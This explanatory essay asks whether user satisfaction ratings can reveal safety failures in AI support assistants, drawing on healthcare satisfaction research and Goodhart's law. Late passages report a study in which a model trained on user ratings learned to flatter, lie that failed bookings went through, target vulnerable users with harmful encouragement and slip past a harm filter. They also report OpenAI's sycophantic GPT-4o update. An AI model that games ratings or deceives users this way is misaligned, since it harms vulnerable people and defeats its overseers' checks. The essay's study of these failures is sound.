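Even without non-response bias, an average rating can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose an assistant badly mishandles 100 of 10,000 cases. 800 customers leave a rating, and those whose cases it did not mishandle give 4.5 stars on average.

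| Ratings from the 100 mishandled cases | Overall average |
|---|---|
| Nobody rates | 4.50 |
| Two people give one star | 4.49 |
| Eight people give one star (the same 8% as everyone else) | 4.47 |
| Eight people give five stars because they haven't noticed the harm | 4.51 |

If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one star, chance alone will move the average of 800 ratings by about 0.035. Eight one-star ratings lower it by the same amount, so a manager could easily mistake the drop for normal monthly variation.

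If all 10,000 customers left a rating and all 100 in the mishandled cases gave one star, the average would still be about 4.47. The average would vary less by chance, so the company could probably tell that something had changed. But 350 customers who each took off one star for a slow reply would lower the average by the same amount.

Reading the low ratings one by one works better than watching the average. At Potteiger's fundraising platform, 9% of ratings were 3 or lower. If ordinary customers here were equally critical, a reviewer would have about 80 low-rated cases to read, and eight of them would be serious failures. That is worth a day's reading, but the reviewer would still miss the other 92 mishandled cases.

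### Estimating the ratings people didn't give

Sentiment scores cover customers who left no rating, and the simplest ones measure only tone. In the Google study, a language model labelled each programmer's message on a five-step scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Nam and colleagues treated the label as a reaction to the assistant's previous answer. The model tended to mistake pasted error messages for anger, so they had it separate out the programmer's own words and score only those.

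This method found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of messages, compared with the 0.6% that got a thumbs up or down. Most other messages were neutral. The labels matched those of human readers 75% of the time, but Nam and colleagues point out that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is subtly wrong.

Other systems judge the whole conversation. Fin's *Understand customer experience at scale with the CX Score* describes a model that looks for signs of good or bad answers, customer effort, strong emotion, and praise or criticism of the product or the company's policies. The model combines these signs into a score from 1 to 5, which Fin says measures how customers feel about the support they got. A conversation would probably get a low score if an angry customer had to explain himself three times and called the bank's rules on payment holds ridiculous.

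Researchers can check these estimates by comparing them with ratings that users gave. Hong and Potteiger, Potteiger, and Chen and colleagues all did this. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did the same with 6,474 replies that 90 people had rated while planning things such as trips and presents. A correlation near 0 would mean that the estimate barely predicts the rating.

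| Study | What made the estimate | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and Potteiger | Language model judging overall satisfaction | 0.65 |
| Potteiger | Language model judging overall satisfaction | 0.47 |
| Potteiger | Language model judging tone | 0.36 |
| Wang and colleagues | Language model that knew the user's past ratings | 0.36 |
| Wang and colleagues | Language models without that history | 0.13 to 0.21 |
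| Chen and colleagues | Language models reading the whole coding session | 0.14 to 0.23 |

These estimates are better than guessing, but they miss many unhappy customers. Potteiger's satisfaction model identified only 31% of the conversations that customers had rated 3 or lower, and about half of its warnings were false alarms. It correctly classified 91% of all rated conversations as favourable or unfavourable, but a program that called every customer satisfied would have been equally accurate, because 91% of the ratings were favourable.

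One reason is that people don't always type what they feel. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and tried to identify the dissatisfied users from their next message. One such message was just "SHORTER". The best methods scored about 33% on a measure where guessing would score 17.8%. The data covered only 107 English conversations, so these figures are rough.

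People also use rating scales differently. In Wang and colleagues' data, predicting a person's rating by reusing a score they had given before achieved a correlation of 0.33, almost as high as the best model's. A company that sees only one conversation from an unknown customer has no earlier score to reuse.

The models can also predict too high a rating when the assistant is polite but unhelpful. Hong and Potteiger read the 39 conversations in which their model had overestimated the rating by at least two points. In 23 of them, the assistant had been fluent and polite but had only partly done what the customer wanted. One customer asked where to buy a product and kept getting general guidance. The model predicted a rating of 4, but the customer gave a 1. The model could make the same error when someone in danger gets a polite but useless reply.

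Some checks compare the software's scores with those of human readers instead of the customers' own. Fin had its most experienced support agents score 2,000 conversations, and its model achieved an F-score of 0.8 against them. (Missed cases and false alarms both lower an F-score, and 1 is perfect.) This shows that the model can approximate the agents' scores, but not that the agents knew how the customers felt. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of people read the same two conversations and chose the one they thought the user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. They agreed only 47% of the time.

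Customers may also know things that software can't infer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had AI models revise answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. In real conversations where only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge that hadn't seen the complaint picked that revision just 34% to 54% of the time. The exact percentages are uncertain because another model classified which revisions worked, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers. The result is still a reason to keep asking customers even if software scores every chat.

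### When every conversation has a score

Scoring every conversation still requires assumptions about customers who left no rating. Hong and Potteiger could check their model only on customers who had left one. They are confident that those customers were more satisfied on average than the rest, but are unsure by how much.

Chen and colleagues use a more careful method. They have a model predict all the missing ratings, then use the real ratings to correct the model's average error. This made their comparisons of coding agents about 40% more precise. But the correction works only if raters and non-raters come from the same population. That is plausible for their programmers, whose rated and unrated sessions looked alike, but much less plausible for people whose partner monitors their phone.

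Scores inferred from transcripts also miss some conversations. Fin scores a conversation only if it contains enough information, and it doesn't score phone calls. If someone types one frightened sentence and leaves, the conversation may not get a score.

Even a perfect estimate of satisfaction would miss the same harm that a five-star rating misses. If the assistant lifts the hold on the scam victim's payment, he thanks it and the chat ends before the money reaches the scammer. The software would correctly give that transcript a high satisfaction score.

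In one of two less serious examples from *GAUGE* (2026), a simulated customer asked an assistant to change all pending T-shirt orders to purple. The assistant said it had done so, and the customer left satisfied. Two automated satisfaction measures gave the conversation 7 out of 7 and human readers gave it 5.5, but the assistant had left one of the orders unchanged. Reading the transcript more closely might not have revealed this, because the error was in the order system.

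In the other example, a maths tutor answered 165 to a problem when the correct answer was 330. The student rated the lesson 10 out of 10. An AI judge gave it 1 out of 7 because the tutor's own working led to 330. The transcript did contain the evidence, but finding it meant checking the answer instead of the student's mood.

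## What healthcare learned from patient satisfaction

Hospitals and clinics have collected satisfaction ratings for much longer than AI companies have. They also keep records of what happened to the patients who gave those ratings, so researchers can check whether the most satisfied patients got the right treatment or lived longer.

Healthcare researchers have never agreed on what patient satisfaction is. Goodrich and Lazenby (2022), in *Elements of patient satisfaction*, reviewed 30 articles and found five definitions, the newest from 2001, and 22 questionnaires. This disagreement matters for the best-known dispute in the field, because one team calls the answers to five questions "satisfaction" and the other calls them "experience".

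### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) studied 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the past year, using a national survey that follows Americans for two years at a time.

Each person reported how often, in the previous 12 months, their doctors and other clinicians had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated all their care over that period from 0 to 10. Fenton and colleagues averaged the five answers and split people into four groups, from least to most satisfied. The researchers could also check death records up to the end of 2006 for 36,428 people, whom they followed for 3.9 years on average. Of these people, 1,396 died.

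The table compares the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, after adjusting for factors like age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic illness, self-reported health and earlier healthcare use.

| | Most satisfied quarter | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |
| Total spending the next year | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
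| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Odds of an emergency visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |

The first row corresponds to a hazard ratio of 1.26, where 1 would mean that both groups died at the same rate. Overall, 3.8% of the people with mortality data died. If 3.8% of the least satisfied had died, a 26% higher rate would mean about 4.8% of the most satisfied died, or one extra death per 100 people over roughly four years. Deaths did not rise steadily with satisfaction. The two middle groups had hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, and those differences from 1 could easily be due to chance.

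People often misreport this study. Patient Safety Learning's *Hospital ratings often depend more on nice rooms than on health care* (2020), citing the *Washington Post*, says that the most satisfied patients were 26% more likely to be dead six months later. The deaths actually occurred over up to six years. The shorter period makes it sound as though the patients died of whatever had pleased them, but someone who praised her doctor in 2001 and died in 2005 may have had several other doctors in between. The summary also conflates the study with a different one about hospital amenities.

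Fenton and colleagues suggested that unnecessary care might be the cause. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good, and doctors often agree, which pleases the patients but exposes them to side effects and complications. Unnecessary care would fit the higher spending and extra admissions.

They also found evidence against a simpler explanation, that very sick people rate their doctors higher because they depend on them more. The most satisfied patients reported better health than the least satisfied, and the hazard ratio rose to 1.44 when the researchers left out people in poor health and people with several chronic diseases.

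But the study had no data on whether any of the treatment was unnecessary or whether it caused any deaths. The survey also had no question about whether patients got what they asked for. Four of its five questions were about whether doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and spent enough time with patients, and a doctor can do all of that while refusing a scan.

### The reply, and the second study

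Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the same data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. They reasoned that if doctors were harming patients by pleasing them, the extra deaths should be of a kind that medical care can affect. Someone with end-stage pancreatic cancer will die whoever treats him. So they separated the deaths that good care could have prevented from those it could not.

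Satisfaction had a statistically significant link to deaths that medicine could not have prevented, but not to preventable ones. This suggests that something other than bad treatment explains the link. Perhaps seriously ill patients are more satisfied because they need and get more of their doctor's time.

The figures are less decisive than that makes them sound. One of the co-authors, Hays (2015), in *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, gives a hazard ratio of 1.26 for unpreventable deaths and 1.23 for preventable ones, so the two are nearly the same. Only 21% of the 1,287 deaths in the reanalysis were preventable. That is about 270 deaths, too few to distinguish a ratio of 1.23 from chance. Xu and colleagues therefore didn't show that satisfied patients are safe from preventable death. They showed that the link is just as strong where poor care is an unlikely cause. (Even that isn't conclusive,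 since unnecessary treatment could hasten a death that good treatment would not have prevented.)

Their other objections are stronger:

- Satisfaction doesn't last. More than half of the respondents had moved to a different quarter a year later, and more than half of the deaths came over two years after the survey. People who were in the top quarter both times died at about the same rate as those who were in the bottom quarter both times (a ratio of 1.09, well within chance). If being satisfied were dangerous, staying satisfied should have been worse.
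- When they tested the five questions separately, only one was significantly linked to death, which was whether clinicians had spent enough time with the patient. That is what one would expect if doctors spend longer with people who are seriously ill, though one such result out of five is weak evidence.

Hays adds that the original effect was implausibly large, since it would mean that a good experience with a doctor is more dangerous than a major chronic disease.

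In 2019 the original team came back with more data. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, with Fenton as a co-author, studied 92,952 people, of whom 907 died. They counted only deaths during the two years of the survey, which left less time for opinions to change. To test whether the satisfied patients had simply been sicker, they adjusted for differences between people in three steps:

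| What they adjusted for | Odds of death, most satisfied quarter against least |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, income and other social factors | 9% lower (could be chance) |
| The same, plus self-reported health | 57% higher |
| The same, plus smoking, chronic illness and use of healthcare | 59% higher |

The gap in deaths appeared only after the researchers adjusted for health, as the survey's designers recommend. If satisfied patients had been sicker, the gap should have been biggest in the first row and each adjustment should have narrowed it. Satisfied people tended to report better health, but they died more often than less satisfied people who reported the same health.

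Jerant and colleagues take this as evidence against the illness explanation, but self-reported health is also an opinion. A cheerful patient may rate both his doctor and his own health generously. If he and a gloomy patient both describe their health as good, the cheerful one is probably sicker, and comparing them would make satisfaction appear to raise the risk of death. The third row partly answers this objection, because a count of prescriptions depends less on mood than a health rating does.

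The association also appeared only in women. Women usually have a lower death rate than men, but that advantage disappeared in the most satisfied quarter of patients. The researchers had not predicted this and call their explanations speculative. They suggest, for example, that very satisfied women may get more unnecessary care or may share some trait that raises their risk of death.

The two teams agree that very satisfied people in this survey died somewhat more often than less satisfied people with similar recorded characteristics. They disagree about why, and nobody has shown that satisfaction caused the deaths. Whichever team is right, the result counts against using satisfaction as a measure of safety. If high scores were a good sign that patients were safe, the most satisfied should have died clearly less often, and they didn't in any of these analyses.

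### Antibiotics for a cold

A doctor's response to a cold is a much better test of whether ratings reward good handling than death rates, which depend on many other things. Viruses cause the vast majority of colds, antibiotics don't work on viruses, and unnecessary prescriptions breed resistant bacteria that can harm other people. So the right response, not prescribing antibiotics, is known in advance, and it often disappoints the patient.

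*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) examined video appointments with Included Health, a US company. The patients were adults with a cold-type infection or bronchitis and no other condition that might justify antibiotics. They could rate the doctor or nurse from one to five stars straight after the call, and did so for 47,695 of 68,607 visits.

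| What the patient got | Rated visits | Five stars | One star | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 0.1% | 4.97 |
| Another medicine, such as a cough suppressant or nasal spray | 29,654 | 95.6% | 0.4% | 4.93 |
| No prescription | 10,967 | 92.4% | 2.4% | 4.83 |

After adjusting for the length of the visit, the diagnosis and other differences, the odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription, and 1.55 times as high with another medicine. These odds ratios make the differences seem larger than the percentages do because nearly everyone gave five stars, and Kambam and colleagues question whether the differences are meaningful.

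The ratings probably don't matter much to a patient choosing a doctor, but they matter more to a manager who looks for bad care by reading the worst-rated visits. Patients gave one star to 396 visits, of which 265 ended without a prescription and only 10 ended with an antibiotic. A manager who read all 396 would find 10 of the 7,074 unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions and spend most of the time on doctors who were right not to prescribe. Some of those doctors may have been rude or rushed, and visits without a prescription were about a minute shorter. But the low ratings would be almost useless for finding unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

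A diagnosis of bronchitis also raised the odds of a five-star rating by about half compared with a cold-type infection. The researchers suggest that patients felt a more serious diagnosis validated their symptoms.

Kambam and colleagues think clinicians can avoid prescribing unnecessary antibiotics and still get high ratings if they offer something for the symptoms and take time to explain. The company had trained its doctors and nurses to do this, partly through a webinar that used role play to show good ways of talking to patients. These clinicians prescribed antibiotics far less often than published rates for telemedicine, by almost 75% for cold-type infections and 50% for bronchitis. More than nine in ten of the patients who left with no prescription still gave them five stars.

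In an earlier study, reported by the trade news site Healthcare Dive, Cleveland Clinic researchers looked at 8,437 online visits for respiratory infections, about 66% of which led to an antibiotic. Of the patients who got an antibiotic, 91% gave top marks, compared with 86% of those who got another medicine and 72% of those who got nothing. The gap between an antibiotic and nothing was 19 percentage points, compared with about 5 at Included Health. Training may account for some of the difference, but Kambam and colleagues had no untrained group to compare. Their study also came later and covered only two conditions, and their patients may have expected antibiotics less.

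Patients in ordinary clinics don't all want antibiotics either. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* covered people with a cough in several countries, 95% of whom were satisfied with their visit. Patients who left without antibiotics were no less satisfied, unless they had hoped for them. *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a review of earlier research, reports that patients were less satisfied at practices that prescribed few antibiotics, but that information and reassurance were associated with high satisfaction.

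The cough study also asked clinicians whether each patient was satisfied. They were right 89% of the time, but random guesses in the same proportions would have been right about as often, because nearly all the patients were satisfied and the clinicians judged nearly all of them to be. Software that estimates satisfaction from transcripts has a similar problem, and it has less information than these clinicians, who were in the room with the patients.

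### Quiet rooms and friendly nurses

Someone recovering from an operation has much less to judge their care by than a patient with a cold, who at least knows whether she got a prescription. In a study of 3,000 US hospitals, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Patients as Consumers in the Market for Medicine* (2020), Cristobal Young and Xinxiang Chen found that neither medical quality nor survival rates had much effect on patient satisfaction. Quiet rooms mattered more than medical quality, and communication with nurses mattered far more than the hospital's death rate. According to Patient Safety Learning, the hospitals where fewer patients died scored only two percentage points higher on satisfaction.

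Young and Chen call this a *halo effect*, in which patients who like the parts of their stay they can see think better of the rest. Young, who called the scores "essentially Yelp reviews" (Medical Xpress, 2020), gives the example of cleanliness. Patients notice emptied bins and changed sheets, but they can't see a virus.

Patients probably can't judge how safe a hospital is. If 2% of patients die at one hospital and 3% at another, a patient can't detect the difference from their own stay. The standard US survey also goes to patients after discharge, so those who died in hospital can't answer it.

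Communication with nurses differs from good food, however, because a patient who can't get a nurse to listen may be unable to report a new pain. The evidence on quiet rooms is mixed. One study that Goodrich and Lazenby reviewed found that satisfaction was linked to cleanliness and to communication with nurses and doctors, but not to quietness.

### The case for asking patients

Many researchers think the critics have gone too far. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, reviewed the research and found that better patient experience often goes with better care. Patients who reported good experiences were more likely to follow recommended treatment and had better clinical outcomes. Hospitals with better-rated care also tended to be safer. They conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between pleasing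 patients and treating them well.

Four of the six people who wrote the reply to Fenton also worked on this review, so the two are not independent. But the review's main finding is plausible, and even Fenton and colleagues cite evidence that satisfied patients follow their doctors' advice more closely. For example, a woman who understands why she needs her blood pressure tablets is more likely to take them.

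Results from individual hospital studies are more mixed. One that Goodrich and Lazenby include found higher satisfaction at hospitals with lower death rates, but no link between satisfaction and complications, readmissions or indicators of patient safety. This is consistent with Young and Chen's results, because better hospitals may well get better ratings on average, but by so little that a rating is hardly any help in judging whether a particular hospital is safe.

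Defenders of patient surveys also object to the word "satisfaction". A patient's answer to "Were you satisfied?" is a verdict that depends on what she expected, while her answer to "How often did your doctor explain things in a way you could understand?" reports something that happened. *Are Positive Experiences with Health Care Bad for Health?* (Hays, 2015) points out that patients are the only source for some of these facts. A reviewer with the full medical record can check that the doctor explained the dose, but only the patient knows whether she understood it. *Should Health Care Providers Be Accountable for Patients' Care Experiences?* (Anhang Price et al., 2014) discusses the complaint that patients lack the expertise to judge care. That complaint has less force when answering the question takes no expertise.

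The same survey that produced the 26% figure shows how much the choice of question can matter. Jerant, Fenton and Franks (2012), in *Primary Care Attributes and Mortality*, looked at five yes-or-no questions about people's usual place of care. Four covered whether it treated new health problems, offered preventive care, referred patients to specialists and opened at night or weekends. The fifth covered whether staff generally asked for the patient's views when choosing between treatments. People with five yes answers had a death rate 21% lower than people with five no answers, with a plausible range from 2% to 36% lower.

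Two studies of the same national survey, by largely the same researchers, found that good ratings were associated with more deaths and good services with fewer. This contrast doesn't establish that factual questions measure safety and ratings don't. The services study counted people with no usual place of care as answering no to all five questions. Without them, the result was no longer statistically significant, although its size hardly changed. People who look after their health may also seek out better clinics. Both studies found only associations, so the services study doesn't prove that good clinics save lives, just as the ratings study doesn't prove that attentive doctors cause deaths.

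The two kinds of question also overlap. Fenton's measure of "satisfaction" consisted mostly of questions about experience, including the one about clear explanations. And a patient can report that an explanation was clear without knowing whether it was correct.

### Which lessons carry over to AI support

The halo effect should carry over to AI assistants, and may well be stronger there. Patients can judge a hospital by its noise, food and nurses, but chatbot users have only the text and speed of the reply to judge by. A prompt, fluent and courteous reply can still contain the wrong emergency number.

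The antibiotic studies are the closest match to a safety case, because the doctor has to refuse something for a reason the patient may not accept. They suggest that refusing lowers satisfaction somewhat, but much less if the person gets an explanation and something useful instead. A bank that keeps a hold on a payment could offer a call from its fraud team, much as a doctor offers a nasal spray. But a patient who wants antibiotics usually has no one coaching him to distrust the doctor, and few people are as attached to a prescription as the scam victim is to his investment, so banks should expect their ratings to fall further than Included Health's did.

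Companies can also learn from how the low ratings were distributed. If an assistant refuses risky requests, those refusals will probably be overrepresented among its one-star chats. The requests it should have refused but answered will be somewhere among the five-star chats, so a team looking for failures needs to read some conversations that customers liked.

The dispute over death rates shows why a link between satisfaction and harm is hard to interpret. Suppose a bank finds that the customers who rated its assistant highest lost the most money to fraud. The assistant may have approved payments without proper checks, or trusting people may both rate assistants generously and fall for more scams, in which case they would have lost the money with any assistant. To tell which, the bank would need to compare customers facing similar risks. Even with dozens of facts about each person, Fenton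 and colleagues could not settle whether they had made such a comparison.

Some benefits of satisfaction found in healthcare don't carry over to AI assistants. Patients who trust their doctors follow their advice, which helps them because most of it is sound. Trust in an AI assistant makes people safer only if its advice is also sound. If an assistant tells a customer to keep charging a swollen power bank, she is in more danger if she trusts it.

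The defence of patient surveys also doesn't extend to the typical customer survey. Anhang Price and colleagues endorse tested questionnaires that follow standard procedures, with recommended sample sizes and adjustments for differences between patients. The survey in the mortality studies asked about a whole year of care. A company that puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under one chat and gets an answer from 8% of its customers has none of these features. Even Included Health, which used a simple star rating, got a response after 69.5% of visits.

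Finally, researchers could have this argument in healthcare only because they were able to match survey answers to death certificates. A support desk that closes a chat about suicidal thoughts usually has no record of what happened to the user afterward, so it couldn't tell if its most satisfied users were dying more often than the others.

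## What happens when satisfaction becomes the target

Once a company uses satisfaction scores to choose between assistants, set staff pay or train a model, the assistant starts changing in whatever way most easily raises the scores.

Economists call the general problem *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government relies on them for control. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

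### Picking the top scorer

Suppose an assistant can answer the same request in 100 ways. Each answer is some amount above or below average in protectiveness and in pleasantness, and its satisfaction score is the sum of those two amounts. The company can't see protectiveness, so it picks the answer with the highest score.

The result depends on how much the answers vary. In the first row of the table, both qualities have a standard deviation of one point, so about two thirds of answers fall within a point of the average. In the other rows, pleasantness has a standard deviation of three points. The last two columns give the typical result in points above or below the average answer, assuming both qualities follow a bell curve.

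| | Correlation between score and protectiveness | Protectiveness of the top scorer | Pleasantness of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualities vary equally | 0.71 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Pleasantness varies three times as much | 0.32 | +0.8 | +7.1 |
| The same, but pleasant answers tend to be less protective (a correlation of −0.5) | −0.19 | −0.5 | +7.1 |

If the company could pick the most protective answer directly, it would get +2.5.

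When protectiveness and pleasantness are unrelated, each contributes to the winner's advantage in proportion to its variance (the standard deviation squared). In the second row, protectiveness accounts for 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, of the variance, so nine tenths of the winner's advantage is pleasantness. The company still gains a little protection, but that gain falls to zero when the correlation between the two qualities reaches −1/3. Below that, the company gets a less protective answer than if it had picked at random.

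The gap between the second and third rows widens if the company picks the best of 10,000 answers instead of 100. Protectiveness rises from +0.8 to +1.2 in the second row but falls from −0.5 to −0.7 in the third. So selecting answers by score does harm only where pleasing people and protecting them conflict. The two seldom conflict over a late parcel, but they do over a payment hold, because lifting the hold is the most pleasant thing the assistant can do.

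The model may also explain why a score can be useful until a company starts trying to raise it. If an assistant's replies are all about equally polite, a bad rating probably means that something went wrong, as in the first row. When the company tries to raise the score, it tests warmer wording, quicker agreement and fewer warnings, all of which are easier to produce than better protection. Pleasantness then varies much more, so the score becomes a less reliable measure of protection.

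### Paying hospitals for survey scores

The US government made patient satisfaction a target when it tied hospital payments to a patient survey. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older Americans, surveys patients after they leave hospital. The survey, known as HCAHPS, used to include three questions about pain, one of which asked how often staff had done everything they could to help with the patient's pain. CMS began publishing hospitals' pain scores in 2008 and using them to help set payments in 2012. Time's *The Obamacare Quirk That Is Fueling the Opioid Epidemic* reported that CMS was allocating about $1.5 billion based on criteria that included the surveys.

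Critics feared that doctors would raise these scores by prescribing opioids, which relieve pain but can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. In interviews for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic*, several clinicians named the payments as one influence on inappropriate opioid use. One hospital doctor recalled that "everybody tried to focus everything on patient satisfaction". But the clinicians also blamed a campaign to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign" that began in 2000, well before the payments.

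Marion General Hospital's experience seemed to confirm the fear. Over 18 months, its emergency room halved its opioid prescription rate. Its patient satisfaction ranking then fell from the 58th percentile to the 14th among 1,100 emergency rooms that used the same survey, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Pain management in ER may significantly impact patient satisfaction*. Defenders of the surveys replied that Marion General was not typical.

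Larger studies mostly support the defenders:

- AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery* describes a study of 47 Michigan hospitals. In the fifth of hospitals that prescribed the most opioids after surgery, 69.1% of patients said their pain was always well controlled. In the fifth that prescribed the least, 69.5% did. All the prescription data came from one insurer.
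- UMass Medical School (2015) reports that the amount of opioid medication patients got in the emergency room had no association with their satisfaction. Waiting times and communication with doctors and nurses mattered far more.
- *Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge* followed 4,273 surgical patients in 25 countries. Those who went home with opioids and those who didn't both gave their pain treatment a median rating of 90 out of 100. The opioid group actually spent more of the next week in severe pain, perhaps because doctors gave opioids to the people they expected to hurt most.

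One study found that, among Medicare patients in 2011, the hospitals with the highest pain-control scores also prescribed opioids most often. But Harvard Medical School's *Opioid Unknowns* calls the link "quite modest", and it explained little of the variation in prescribing between hospitals, some of which prescribed almost twice as often as others.

These studies tested whether prescribing opioids is associated with higher satisfaction scores, and the association seems to be very weak. In the model's terms, the harmful option was not much more pleasant than the safe one, so a hospital trying to raise its score had little reason to choose the harmful one. Prescribing antibiotics for a cold, however, does raise ratings somewhat.

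Doctors could still have prescribed more opioids because they believed it would help their satisfaction scores, but the evidence on this is limited. In *American Society of Plastic Surgeons Member Post-Operative Opioid Prescribing Patterns*, about half of the surgeons worked in practices that used satisfaction surveys as a performance measure, and their reported opioid prescribing did not differ significantly from that of the other surgeons. However, satisfaction directly affected pay for only about one in ten surgeons. None of these studies compared the same hospitals before and after the payments began, which would have been a better test.

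In November 2016, CMS removed the pain questions from the payment formula, with effect from the 2018 financial year. CMS (2016) stated that there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions influenced prescribing, but that it wanted to remove any financial pressure clinicians might feel. It wrote new questions about how well staff talked to patients about their pain. In 2018 it proposed dropping those too, out of an "abundance of caution" (Fierce Healthcare, *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic*), and it later did.

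This was a reasonable precaution, given how dangerous opioids are. But the episode is poor evidence that paying for satisfaction caused the opioid epidemic, or even made it noticeably worse. The incentive was also weak, because less than 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments depended on the whole survey. And a doctor who thought a prescription was wrong could refuse to write it.

### Training a model on simulated users

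A hospital manager can only urge doctors to raise their satisfaction scores, but a developer can directly change how a language model answers by training it on ratings.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model on user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. In each round, the researchers took the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and trained the model to answer more like the good ones and less like the bad ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

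They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

| Situation | What tended to earn a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | Supporting the wish | Encourage the user, sometimes with advice on how to go about it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking had gone through, or talk the user out of the trip |
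| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in almost all of these situations, except for some of the advice chats. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training, and further training made the behaviour more extreme. Gemma-2 models showed the same pattern, including the largest, which was more than three times the size of Llama.

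It's unrealistic to assume that everyone in a therapy-style chat would reward bad advice, so the researchers reran those chats with only 2% of users doing so, while the other 98% gave good ratings to sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart using details about the user at the start of the chat. It encouraged the 2% to harm themselves or others while advising the rest properly. The details often suggested that a vulnerable user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even without such hints.

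This happens because, when 98% of users already get good advice and rate it highly, training can raise the score only by pleasing the other 2%. A manager watching the average would see a small improvement. Safety cases are probably rarer than 2% in most services, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened as the vulnerable group got smaller.

They tried two ways of preventing it. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In the therapy chats, the examples improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. Those tests were poor detectors anyway, since many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original, and the one that targeted 2% of users showed no difference.

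The second method used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. But in the booking chats, the model stopped lying about bookings and started discouraging users from travelling, for instance with a question about whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter rarely caught this, so the model learned to give answers that both satisfied users and passed the filter.

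The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before it answered, but that didn't help either. The model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

The main limitation is that Williams and colleagues designed the users, including some who rewarded harmful answers. Their study therefore doesn't show how many real users do this, although the thumbs ratings of Claude conversations suggest that some do. The models were also small by 2024 standards and are far behind those that companies use now. A more capable model might retain its safety training better, or it might be better at identifying which users to flatter.

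### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months later OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

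OpenAI trains its models with several *reward signals*, which are scores for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI had a sensible reason to add it, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

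Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. The update also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of past chats, and OpenAI published no figures that separate the effects.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour before the release:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
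- It gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like it.
- Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly "off". They were more worried about its tone and style, and they did not explicitly report sycophancy.

OpenAI also had safety tests, which included questions about suicide and health but mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company went with the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

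The trial with users was a weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn more of them. If the model had learned to do that by agreeing with people, the trial would have counted it as an improvement. The expert testers, who were judging something other than user satisfaction, were the ones who noticed a problem.

The testers' warning was vague, though, and a company that cancelled every release because a few testers felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI would have found it harder to overrule the testers if it had asked them to check for sycophancy and defined it for them.

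By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the standing instructions the model gets before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised several changes:

- It would test for sycophancy before each release.
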